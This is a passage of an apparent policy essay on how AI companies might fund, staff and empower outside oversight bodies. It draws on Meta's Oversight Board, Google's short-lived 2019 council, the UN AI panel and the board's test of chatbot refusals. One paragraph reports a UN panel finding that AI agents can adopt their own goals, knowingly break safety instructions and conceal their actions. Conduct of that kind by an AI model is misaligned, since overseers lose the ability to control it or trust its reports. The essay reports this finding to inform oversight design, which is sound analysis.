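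Platformer links the cuts to Meta's spending on AI infrastructure and its shift from human moderators to automated systems. It does not describe them as revenge for a decision. The motive makes little practical difference to the board, because the board depends on funding from a single company whose priorities have changed.

A company could avoid this problem with a permanent endowment. If a body costs $10 million a year and its fund can safely pay out 4 percent annually, the company must put in $250 million up front. A rolling reserve requires less money at the start. The company pays in $30 million, then tops up the fund each January so that it always holds three years' budget. If the company stops paying, the body has three years to finish its work, look for other money and tell the public what has happened. The charter should also fix how the budget rises, because a council that began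 with one chatbot may have to review a dozen products five years later.

Several companies could share the cost, as the Just Security essay proposed, but Meta's board tried to recruit other companies and failed. In the conversation with Frazier and Klonick, Yoshino says that other companies saw the board as too closely tied to Meta, worried about confidentiality and did not want to give a competitor the credit. He adds that they could learn from the board's published opinions without paying. Klonick spoke to people at companies that had considered similar boards, including TikTok, and found that the companies had declined mainly because their reputations were not suffering as badly as Meta's.

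Yoshino now thinks the board would have done better with several funders from the beginning, but that no single body should oversee the whole industry. According to Platformer, Meta and the board have discussed having the board's trust break with Meta and create a new entity to do similar work for other technology platforms. The new entity would have to persuade companies to pay for something that most of them have already turned down.

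### What the body may see

Meta's charter lets the Oversight Board request information it reasonably needs for its deliberations. The May 2026 funding announcement also renewed Meta's commitment to answer the board's questions about cases Meta refers to it. Yoshino compares the board's view of Meta's operations to looking through a keyhole, though it is still a better view than anyone else outside the company has. This limited view may be enough to judge one post, since the post itself is most of the evidence. An AI model is harder to judge because much of the evidence lies in how the company trained it, what its tests found and which warnings managers received.

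A charter should therefore provide for three kinds of access:

- **Documents.** The body should be entitled to whole categories, such as all trial results and incident reports for a product, because members cannot ask by name for a report they have never heard of. If the company withholds something, it should list the document and give its reason.
- **Staff.** Members should be able to interview engineers and safety researchers without a manager in the room. An employee who answers honestly also needs protection from retaliation.
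- **Models.** The body or its testers should be able to use a model before release, including a version without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the model itself is safe or whether one removable filter is doing all the work.

The company has good reasons to limit the body's access to some information. Logs of private conversations can expose users, and a leaked description of a security flaw can help an attacker. Members can inspect such material on the company's premises, or leave the closest inspection to an auditor who reports to them. If the two sides disagree about whether the body needs a document, someone other than the company should decide, such as a retired judge both sides have accepted in advance. Otherwise, if the body has a right to "reasonable" access, the company decides what is reasonable.

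### What outsiders can learn without the company's help

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are less willing to criticize governments that punish criticism. The test needed no special access. It was the board's first research of its own beyond social media moderation, and Meta had "no role" in it, according to Bell (2026) in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

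The researchers chose ten jurisdictions and ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each jurisdiction, the researchers picked four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution and the government as a whole.

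They then wrote seven requests. Two asked for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether there were good reasons to join a protest against the target. Of the last two, one asked for an argument that violence against the target was justified, and the other for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. The researchers sent each request five times because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Ten models, ten jurisdictions, four targets, seven requests and five repetitions make 14,000 queries. Technical failures removed 476, leaving 13,524 responses.

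All the queries were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, which was not one of the jurisdictions tested. The models ran mainly on computers in the United States. The researchers turned off the cloud services' additional content filters to measure the models alone. People labeled 1,090 responses as refusals or compliance, and the researchers used these labels to build automatic classifiers for the rest. A limerick that contained no criticism counted as a refusal. On 390 new examples, the classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97 percent of the time.

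When the researchers asked for critical flyers and limericks, the models refused 14 percent of requests about the permissive jurisdictions and 34 percent of requests about the restrictive ones. Each figure is based on up to 2,000 queries. The rate at which the models refused to give an opinion did not differ significantly. When they gave one, they were more likely to advise supporting a permissive government and to advise against protesting a restrictive one. They often cited the danger to protesters, so some of these answers may reflect reasonable caution rather than sympathy for the government.

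The models' explanations were less informative than the refusal rates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited the country's law against insulting the monarchy. Other models cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders when the target was Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, then produced flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles III. The board warns that a model's account of its own behavior is not reliable evidence of what caused that behavior.

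The board could not establish the cause by other means either. The pattern might come from biases in the training data, from the combined effect of several methods of training a model to behave well, or from a deliberate restriction. Someone inside the companies could start to tell which explanation is right by reading the instructions given to the people who rate model answers, or by asking for a record of government requests. The board also tested only a few prompts in one language, and did not test the chatbot apps people normally use. Companies change their models often, so the exact rates may already be out of date.

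Even so, four months after sending the queries, a body with modest means found a measurable difference that the companies had not disclosed. An advisory council could run similar tests through ordinary customer accounts, and its charter should state that the company will not block them. These tests would help only after a model's release, since the council would need the company's cooperation to test it earlier.

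The test also shows that the board has little leverage outside Meta. The board asked AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. The Associated Press emailed several of the companies and received no immediate replies, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. Meta has to respond publicly to the recommendations in the board's regular cases, but the other five companies have not promised to do so.

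### The dispute over voluntary oversight

A company originally agreed to all these powers, including the irrevocable trust. Critics argue that such an arrangement mainly serves the company. In February 2025, after Meta changed its policies without consulting the board, the Global Coalition for Tech Justice urged the members to resign together. The coalition represents more than 250 organizations and individuals, including human rights advocates and fact-checkers. Its open letter accused Meta of hiding its disregard for human rights "behind the curtains of an oversight board that has no real power", as Engadget reported. Members of Congress called the board "toothless" in a letter to Zuckerberg. The Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of longtime critics, declared the experiment a failure.

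The board's co-chairs replied that they were investigating how the new policies affected current cases. They said the board would keep issuing binding decisions, as well as recommendations that Meta had to respond to. Keeping these powers is the main argument for staying. Meta has committed to answer each recommendation within 60 days, so the public can see when it declines one and why. A mass resignation would have drawn attention once and ended the members' access to the company. But the public record of refusals covers only what the board has had a chance to recommend. Meta did not ask for the board's advice on the January 2025 changes, so the record shows no refusal.

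Yoshino also disputes the claim that the board protects Meta from regulation, and has seen no evidence that it delayed the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The law took effect while the board existed, but this is weak evidence because nobody can observe what lawmakers would have done without the board, and Yoshino has an interest in the answer. Critics have a more recent reason for concern because President Trump, when presenting the White House Accord's voluntary commitments, said that AI firms should police themselves.

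Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) calls the board an "industry-leading model of independent oversight". Klonick has heard senior people at Meta who once opposed the board praise it, partly because its members do difficult thinking that would otherwise fall to the company's policy team. This praise may mean that the board improves Meta's decisions, but it could also mean that the board seldom asks Meta for major sacrifices.

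Defenders of voluntary oversight also argue that it can be set up faster than legislation. Yoshino and Lemos argue that legislation always lags behind the technology, while a company can create an oversight body and give it access as soon as it chooses to. But companies seldom choose to. Facebook acted when its reputation was in crisis, and Yoshino predicts that AI companies will not set up comparable boards until they face a disaster on a similar scale. If that prediction is right, voluntary oversight would come too late for the people harmed in the disaster, even if it came sooner than legislation.

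A law could require every frontier developer to accept outside review before then. It could also fund the work through a levy on the companies and penalize them for withholding documents, so that none could save money or gain time by refusing. Yoshino accepts that only lawmakers can stop a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its standards because its competitors have. Legal oversight carries a different risk because governments sometimes want to suppress criticism of themselves, as the board's own test illustrates. A law can reduce that risk by guaranteeing the reviewers' funding and access while preventing ministers from controlling their appointment or conclusions.

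## Choosing the members

An oversight body with secure funding and full access to information is still of little use if nobody accepts its members. In 2019 Google announced an AI ethics council and closed it eight days later, after protests over two of its members.

### Google's council of 2019

In 2018, Google's employees rebelled against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the US military. The company gave up the project and published AI principles. In March 2019, it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on questions such as bias in machine learning and the proper use of facial recognition. According to Leopold, in *Google Brings in Outside AI Advisors*, the council had eight members, three women and five men. Most worked at universities, in fields from machine learning to philosophy and economics, and the others came from think tanks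 or ran technology companies. Google planned four meetings that year, starting in April, and a public report on the discussions. Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, add that Google expected the members to work without pay.

One of the disputed members was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Critics objected to her views on LGBT people, immigrants and the environment, and nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition for her removal. The other disputed member was Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Her appointment was awkward so soon after Project Maven. A third member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. Google then closed the council before it met.

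MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected fourteen experts' views on what Google should have done. Several criticized how Google chose the council's members. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted companies to publish their selection criteria. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University noted that Google had not explained its criteria when it announced the council, and wondered who inside the company had picked the members. Ellen Pao, the founder of Project Include, thought it was a huge mistake not to tell members whom they would be working with. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, objected that the council had only one philosopher, and said that a council on AI law with one lawyer would raise "serious red flags".

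Other criticisms concerned the council's mandate. Candelon and colleagues point out that nobody knew which projects it would monitor, to whom it would report or which executives would act on its advice. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a council with the authority to reject projects. Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, also wanted it to have clear powers, and reported a common complaint that Google's AI principles were too flexible to threaten the company's growth plans. Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change a product.

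These two failures need different remedies. Published criteria would have given Google a standard by which to defend James's appointment or withdraw it, and the council might have survived. But even with eight members everyone respected, the council would still have had no project to review and no executive obliged to answer it. A stronger mandate alone would probably have made the protest worse, because it would have given James more power. The council closed too early for anyone to know how its mandate would have worked.

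### How many members

Existing bodies vary widely in size. Anthropic's trust has five seats, Google's council had eight members and Meta's Oversight Board has about twenty. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, and the European Union's can have up to 60.

A small body can discuss a question properly, but absences and conflicts of interest affect it more. If one of five members is ill and another has to withdraw because of a conflict, two of the remaining three can decide a vote. A large body covers more fields and can share out the work, but few members contribute usefully in a meeting of 40.

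Large bodies divide into small groups. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the rules for the EU panel, lets the Commission assign each task to a lead expert and two contributors. Meta's Oversight Board began with panels of five for each case. Four members came from the whole board at random and the fifth came from the region the post mainly affected, according to Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board*. Random selection makes it hard for anyone to arrange a friendly panel. An AI company's body would have to reserve some places by expertise, because random selection alone might leave a panel on biological weapons without a biologist.

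A body that oversees a single company probably needs 9 to 15 members, so that two small groups can work at once and everyone can still speak at a full meeting.

### Which kinds of expertise

The guide *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* recommends five kinds of members: technical, ethical, legal and subject-matter experts, and citizens who can represent public concerns. The technical experts also have to make sure that the other members understand the system they are judging. The guide's example committee has nine roles, including a data scientist, an information ethicist, a specialist in European data protection law, a consumer advocate and the organization's own lawyer. An external body can invite the company's lawyer to answer questions without giving the lawyer a vote.

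A frontier developer's body also needs people who understand cyberattacks, biological risks, mental health and human rights. Members from different fields would ask different questions about the chatbot that writes to teenagers at night. An engineer would ask for trial results broken down by hour, because a daily average could hide late-night use. An adolescent psychiatrist would ask about lost sleep, and a lawyer would ask whether a 13-year-old can meaningfully consent.

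One technical member is too few. The company's engineers would have to convince only that person, and no one else on the body could tell if he or she had made a mistake.

Candelon and colleagues propose mixing outsiders with company staff and having a senior executive, ideally the chief risk officer, chair the body. This gives the body direct access to decision-makers, but it also lets management set the agenda. An external body can get most of the benefit by having the executive attend without a vote.

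### Seats for people the AI affects

Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, told MIT Technology Review that Google should also learn from "experts on their own lived experiences" and pay communities to review its products. People who have experienced a harm may recognize it in a product plan before an academic does. A seat also gives them a vote and access to confidential documents, which a consultation would not.

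Facebook heard an argument against reserving seats for particular groups when it consulted outsiders about its own board. According to Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019), many of them stressed that "the board is not a parliament". They thought Facebook's users were too diverse for a small board to represent them all, and that members who spoke for their own group might neglect the rest. They preferred members who would serve all users.

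A charter can require that some members have direct experience of harm from AI or have worked with people harmed by it. It can also call for these members to judge every question on its merits rather than act as delegates for a group. One nineteen-year-old member cannot speak for all teenagers, so the body still has to consult others.

### Geographic and political breadth

People in different countries use the same model in different ways and notice different faults. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) cites the panel's finding that developers optimize their models for very few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Members who all work in English might never ask whether a safety filter catches a dangerous request in Amharic. The range of members also affects whether people accept a body's conclusions.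 In Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a former negotiator for 134 developing countries argues that governments trust institutions that represent a range of national circumstances.

A broad body can publish quickly, although the usual objection is that it is slow. The UN's AI panel has members from every region, and it published a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face within three months. To do so, it accepted less scrutiny than its annual report receives and released an unedited version. Oweke notes that the UN-backed panel on climate change takes six to seven years over each round of reports, and its counterpart on biodiversity takes three. But much of this time goes to reviewing drafts and getting governments to approve summaries, which a company's body need not do.

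A more serious objection is that a broad body may lack the technical knowledge to question engineers. If every seat has to satisfy a quota for region, sex and profession, the strongest technical candidate may not fit any vacancy. The UN had more than 2,600 applicants, or 65 for each seat, and chose 19 women and 21 men. A single company's body will attract far fewer candidates. The European Commission makes its quotas conditional. It appoints at least one expert from each member state only if a qualified person applies and the panel can still cover the necessary fields. It prefers the underrepresented sex only when two candidates are equally qualified.

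Political breadth is harder to write into a charter. The D.C. Council's *§ 1–1162.03. Composition; term; qualifications; removal*, the law on Washington's government ethics board, allows no more than three of the five members to belong to the same party. A company with users in a hundred countries cannot balance parties this way, but it can still look for members who disagree politically. Its many conservative users have less reason to trust a body with no conservatives on it. Members who share politics may also overlook an objection that would immediately occur to half the public.

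Google's critics answered that an appointment like James's harmed other people. Jake Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, argued that politically marginal groups are likely to suffer the worst harm from automated decisions. Gregory wanted the council to apply human rights law and would have excluded anyone with a record of discrimination. A charter can partly satisfy both sides by calling for members with different views on government, religion and free speech, and requiring all of them to accept the standard the body applies. People will still argue about who meets that requirement, so the company should publish it before anyone proposes names.

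### Appointment, terms and removal

The company usually has to start the selection process because the oversight body has no members yet. Under the Oversight Board's charter, Meta picked the first co-chairs and then chose the other members jointly with them. Since then, a committee of the board has selected new members, and the trustees have formally appointed them. Meta and the public may propose candidates. This reduces Meta's influence over time, although members who choose their own successors may pick people like themselves.

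The UN held an open call with published criteria, then the secretary-general recommended candidates and the General Assembly appointed them. A company could copy part of this by setting up a selection committee on which it has only one vote. The committee should tell each finalist who the others are, which would meet Pao's objection. It should also publish the shortlist two weeks before it appoints anyone. If Google had published its shortlist this way, it would have heard the objections to James while it could still respond without closing the council.

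Facebook's *Draft Charter* (2019) notes that longer terms let members learn more about the company's work, while shorter terms bring in fresh views. It proposes three-year terms with one automatic renewal. Experts on the EU panel serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew, so those who want to stay have a reason to avoid displeasing the Commission. Automatic renewal avoids this problem, and so does leaving the choice to the other members, as Anthropic's trust does.

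Washington's ethics board shows how to stagger terms. The normal term is six years, but of the five original members, one served for two years, two for four and two for six. So no more than two members' terms end at the same time.

The Oversight Board's trustees may dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. This protection depends on what the code prohibits. If it banned "conduct that harms the company", almost any criticism would be grounds for dismissal. Safer grounds are hiding a conflict of interest, leaking confidential material, serious misconduct and missing, say, three meetings in a row. The European Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants who did not get a seat, so it can replace a dismissed expert without starting a new search.

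*Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* recommends a ban on retaliation against members and suggests keeping individual votes anonymous. Anonymity protects members whose careers depend on the industry, but it also prevents the public from seeing whether members with ties to the company tend to vote in its favor. An external body should therefore at least publish the vote count and the names of anyone who withdrew.

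### Pay

Google offered the members of its council no pay. Axon paid the members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. Unpaid seats suit professors and executives, who have salaries from elsewhere, but a youth worker paid by the hour could not afford to take one.

Generous pay, on the other hand, may make members reluctant to lose it. A company can reduce this problem by fixing the pay for the whole term and drawing it from a fund it cannot take back. It should pay every member at the same rate, including for work it did not request. The EU's rules fall short on unrequested work, because they let members of its panel start work on a formal warning about a dangerous model on their own initiative but provide pay only for tasks that the EU's AI Office has requested.

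### Expertise and independence

Only a few companies train frontier models, so the people who understand these models best have often worked for one of them. Others own shares in a developer, depend on its research grants or hope to work there. A charter that excludes all of them will produce a body that the company can easily mislead, but without any exclusions, people friendly to the company may end up reviewing it.

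The EU considered a strict rule on conflicts of interest for its Scientific Panel and then relaxed it. *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, commented on the draft and urged the Commission to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. The final version requires members to be independent of AI developers, but not free of every conflict of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). During their term, members may not have a job or contract with a developer that could affect their independence. They must also publicly declare other relevant interests, including those of close relatives. An engineer could therefore join the panel the day after leaving a developer, as long as he or she declared the connection.

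The strict view has some force. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a network of science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent. But EFSA's *Declaration of interests* (2026), a form that the EU's food safety authority publishes for each person, begins by noting that expertise comes from experience and that an interest is not necessarily a conflict. The form lists investments, management posts and advisory roles, with their dates and effect on the person's earnings, so readers can tell a single paid lecture from a second career.

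Another solution is to admit insiders but limit their number. The OIA, the British body that handles students' complaints about their universities, has a board with lay, student and university perspectives. According to its *Our Board*, members with a university perspective can never form a majority.

### The dispute over the UN panel

The UN's AI panel collects declarations of interest but does not publish them. Under the resolution that created the panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when they apply, and members must keep the information up to date. The resolution also encourages companies and foundations to give money, provided the contributions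 are public.

Oweke points out that four of the members have their main job at large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft among the appointees. Ties to governments can also cause concern. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated.

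In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues examined the panel's first report. The report listed its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the amounts, the conditions or the members' declarations of interest. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture, meaning control of the panel by the interests it assesses. They compared the panel with three older bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the climate panel has a standing committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues recommended full publication and a committee that could require members to withdraw from a subject. One of the group had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

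The dispute intensified in September. On the 21st, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, which it summarized in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

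The UN had already given a general answer on independence in its *FAQ*, which says that members must disclose their interests, UN staff do not direct the scientific work, and the panel's findings do not need UN approval. This answer covers members' own interests and interference by the UN, but not donors. The public also has to trust that someone at the UN has read the declarations and acted on them.

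The brief was critical of OpenAI. The panel found that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. But a harsh finding does not rule out bias, since a donor with money in one company may benefit from criticism of another. If the panel had published every declaration and donation in advance, readers could have judged the ties for themselves. A company's oversight body should publish the same information on the day it announces its members.

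### A specimen membership

The following membership of 13 would suit a frontier developer whose models are used by the public, including teenagers, and could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

| Seats | Expertise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Training and testing of AI models | They can check one another, and two remain if one has to withdraw |
| 2 | Security: one cyber, one biological | The two fields have little in common, and both involve severe risks |
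| 1 | Child and adolescent psychiatry | Some harm from chatbots is clinical, and engineers may not recognize it |
| 2 | Law: one human rights, one product safety | One knows what the company owes to people, the other how regulators handle dangerous products |
| 1 | Ethics | Some disputes are about values and remain after everyone agrees on the facts |
| 1 | Accident investigation, from aviation or medicine | Incidents need someone who knows how to reconstruct them |
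| 1 | Work and employment | The company's customers may use its models to replace or monitor their staff |
| 2 | Direct experience of harm from AI, or of work with those harmed | They can recognize problems that the specialists overlook |

No more than five members should come from the company's home country, and the rest should come from at least three other regions. The UN's limit of two per country would be too strict for a body of this size, because people with experience of frontier models live in so few places. If the selection committee cannot find a qualified biosecurity expert abroad, it should appoint one from the home country and use other seats to maintain the geographic balance.

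Members would serve three years and could serve one more term if the other members agreed. At the start, four members would serve two years, four would serve three years and five would serve four years. After that, no more than five terms would end in any one year, so replacing a majority of seven would take at least two rounds of appointments.

Under the conflict-of-interest rules, no member could hold a job, contract or shares with any frontier developer, since a competitor's employee might gain from delaying a launch. Up to three members could have worked for a developer in the previous three years, which would bring in recent knowledge but leave them four votes short of a majority. Members with a research grant from the company would declare it and withdraw from any matter related to it. No member could take a job with the company for two years after their membership ends.

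For an urgent review, a panel of five would include two members from the technical and security seats, one from the field most relevant to the case (the psychiatrist, for the night-time chatbot) and two chosen by lot. At most one of the five could be a recent employee of a developer.

If each member works 40 days a year at $1,500 a day, the annual cost is $60,000 per person, or $780,000 for all 13 members. The body should also have money for its own engineers, who can test models full time and explain the results to the members. Since members can rely on these engineers for technical help, the selection committee can turn down a technically strong candidate whose ties to the company are too close.

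## Consulting the people the AI affects

A thirteen-member body is unlikely to include a teenager who confides in a chatbot or a contractor who rates its answers. It has to hear from them in other ways, and it should first decide how much influence to offer them. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, use a scale from IAP2, an international association for people who organize public consultations. An organizer can inform the public, consult it, involve it throughout, collaborate with it on the options, or empower it to decide. Each level carries a promise, and at the highest level the organizer promises to carry out whatever the public decides. An advisory council cannot promise that, so it should tell contributors plainly in the invitation that they can only influence a recommendation.

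### Matching the method to the question

An open call for comments lets anyone send in written evidence. It costs little and can bring in research or legal knowledge that the members lack. But people have to hear about the call, understand it and find time to write, so it mostly attracts organizations that already follow the subject. The body can use the facts and arguments in the comments, but it should not count the comments as votes.

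Meetings with affected communities work better when a harm falls heavily on one group or when few of its members would write a formal submission. For example, experts told the Oversight Board that in some socially conservative communities, an AI-generated video of a fully clothed woman with men can lead to forced marriage or violence (*Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, 2026 decision). A rule that covers only nudity would miss such a video.

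Workers can describe what the company has left out of its documents. Besides interviewing them privately, the body should let them report anonymously. Whistleblower Frances Haugen revealed Meta's cross-check program, which gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. The public had not known about the program and could not have commented on it without her disclosure. The Oversight Board then announced a meeting with Haugen and invited public comments. Its review led to 32 recommendations, and Meta admitted that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's report on its first five years.

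User appeals show where a product is going wrong. At the board's suggestion, Meta began letting users explain their appeals. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals under its hateful conduct rules, and 80 percent of those users added an explanation. An oversight body can read a random sample when there are too many appeals to read in full. If 40 of 400 randomly chosen complaints about a chatbot concern messages sent at night, the true share among all complaints is probably between 7 and 13 percent.

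A survey can estimate how common an opinion is, though most respondents answer quickly and know little about the subject. A citizen panel takes longer, because the organizer invites people at random, adjusts the selection so that the group resembles the population, and gives the members information and time to discuss it before they answer. Panels suit questions about trade-offs, such as how much privacy teenagers should give up for protection, but are less suited to technical questions, such as whether a model can break into a company's network.

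To review a chatbot that messages teenagers at night, the oversight body could start with a sample of complaints and then meet teenagers, parents and clinicians separately. If the teenagers and parents disagreed about who should control the messages, a citizen panel could weigh the arguments. Meanwhile, the body could put out an open call for research on sleep.

### How the Oversight Board consults

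Meta's Oversight Board has received more than 11,000 public comments since it began work in 2020. Its usual procedure has six steps:

1. The board selects a case from Meta's referrals or from users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals.
2. The board publishes a description of the case and the issues on which it wants comments.
3. Anyone may comment, usually for about two weeks. For its first cases, in December 2020, the Oversight Board allowed only seven days. In a 2024 call, on *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures*, the Oversight Board set a limit of five pages and accepted English and certain other languages. Commenters could choose whether to have their comments published.
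4. The board sends questions to Meta and consults outside experts. It also holds roundtables with affected groups.
5. The members decide the case and publish their reasons. The decision gives the number of comments from each region, summarizes their themes and cites individual comments by number.
6. Meta carries out the ruling and replies to any recommendations.

Readers can use the numbered citations to trace an argument from a comment to the decision. Three cases about AI-generated content show how much the comments mattered.

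### Whether the comments changed the decisions

In September 2025, an Instagram user posted a reportedly AI-generated video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear briefly visible. Someone who knew the woman appealed, saying that the video impersonated her without her consent. Meta restricted the video to adults but left it up. The company told the board that it had no indication the woman was real because she had not reported the video herself.

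The Oversight Board received 13 comments on this case. Six came from Asia, Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa, three from Europe, and three from the United States and Canada. Only one came from Latin America and the Caribbean, although the board lists the case under Colombia, Mexico and Peru. In March 2026, the board also consulted advocacy groups, academics and intergovernmental organizations.

Several commenters argued that Meta left too much of the reporting to victims. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* proposed letting victims choose a friend, relative or charity caseworker to report for them. The institute's members include people who have run safety systems at large platforms. The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended "connected accounts", which would work almost the same way.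 But it had recommended something similar in an earlier case about bullying, so the comments may have reinforced an idea the board's members already had.

The board also considered the Integrity Institute's proposal to scan posts for the faces of users who had signed up for protection. It rejected the idea because facial recognition threatens privacy and may work less fairly for marginalized groups. The institute had raised the same concern when it made the proposal.

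Comments had less visible influence on the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a decision about a fake video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. The board received six comments, four from Europe and two from the United States. It cited one on how fake videos filled the gap left by internet blackouts during the war, and another on how quickly such videos spread. The comments provided useful background, but the most immediate result came from the board's own questions. When it asked Meta who was behind the page that posted the video, Meta investigated, disabled three accounts and removed the page.

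Public comments had their clearest influence in the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), a case about images resembling an Indian woman and an American woman. The board received 88 comments, 24 from Central and South Asia. The RATI Foundation, an Indian charity that helps victims get such images removed, wrote that it had never heard of the rule Meta used against them, which was in the bullying policy. The board cited this comment in arguing that the rule belonged in the policy on sexual exploitation. The charity had told the board something about how people used the reporting system that its members could not have learned by reading the rule.

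Many of the 88 comments also criticized Meta for automatically closing complaints that nobody had reviewed within 48 hours. The board shared the concern but made no recommendation. It explained that it did not know enough about how Meta used automatic closing across its policies, and the public comments could not supply that information.

Outsiders still cannot tell what the board would have decided without the comments. A body could make this easier to judge by recording its members' provisional views before they read the comments and later publishing what changed, but members who have already taken a position may defend it.

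### Surveys and public forums on AI

OpenAI has used a survey to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings, without having read the Model Spec. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

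OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher drafted some after reading the responses, and a model drafted others by looking for patterns. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. They also considered risks the survey did not cover, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. OpenAI published the survey data, so other researchers can check its interpretation. But although the public influenced the rules, OpenAI controlled every stage of the process. It chose the prompts, admitted only people who could read English, and never asked participants whether the final proposals matched their views.

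In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal on how companies should design AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, a representative sample of 503 people from India and the United States discussed the topic and answered survey questions. They supported using agents for repetitive and low-risk work. They were wary of using them for high-risk medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to give final approval. They also wanted agents to ask users about their culture rather than infer it from location or language.

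These answers are specific enough to guide a product. Meta called the forum a possible blueprint for further collaboration, but in its account it did not name any product or policy that the companies changed as a result. An earlier Meta forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and recorded their views before and after discussion, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page. A forum like this can show whether people change their minds when they learn more, but not whether a company took their views into account.

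Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project brought together 1,000 people to draft a constitution, or set of rules, for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for gathering such input and using it to train a language model. With this method, people can influence a model more directly than they could through a report, although the developer still decides which model to release.

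AI agents might also take part on people's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). They asked 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities and compared three ways of taking part: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most participants preferred to speak for themselves. Sending an agent came second, and closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between using the single system and joining the discussion.

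Agents could help a body consult people about confidential plans, which it cannot show to hundreds of participants. But they bring a new kind of unfairness. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and that their influence also depended on the underlying AI model. A body that uses agents should therefore give everyone the same model and message length, and keep some seats in the discussion for people.

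### How consultation fails

Even a consultation that attracts many comments can reach only a few kinds of people. Aaronson and Moreno studied government consultations on AI in three countries. Australia received 510 comments, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 came from academia and only one from a private individual. Aaronson and Moreno observe that the few people who answer such calls tend to be policy insiders, whose views are already heard in the capital.

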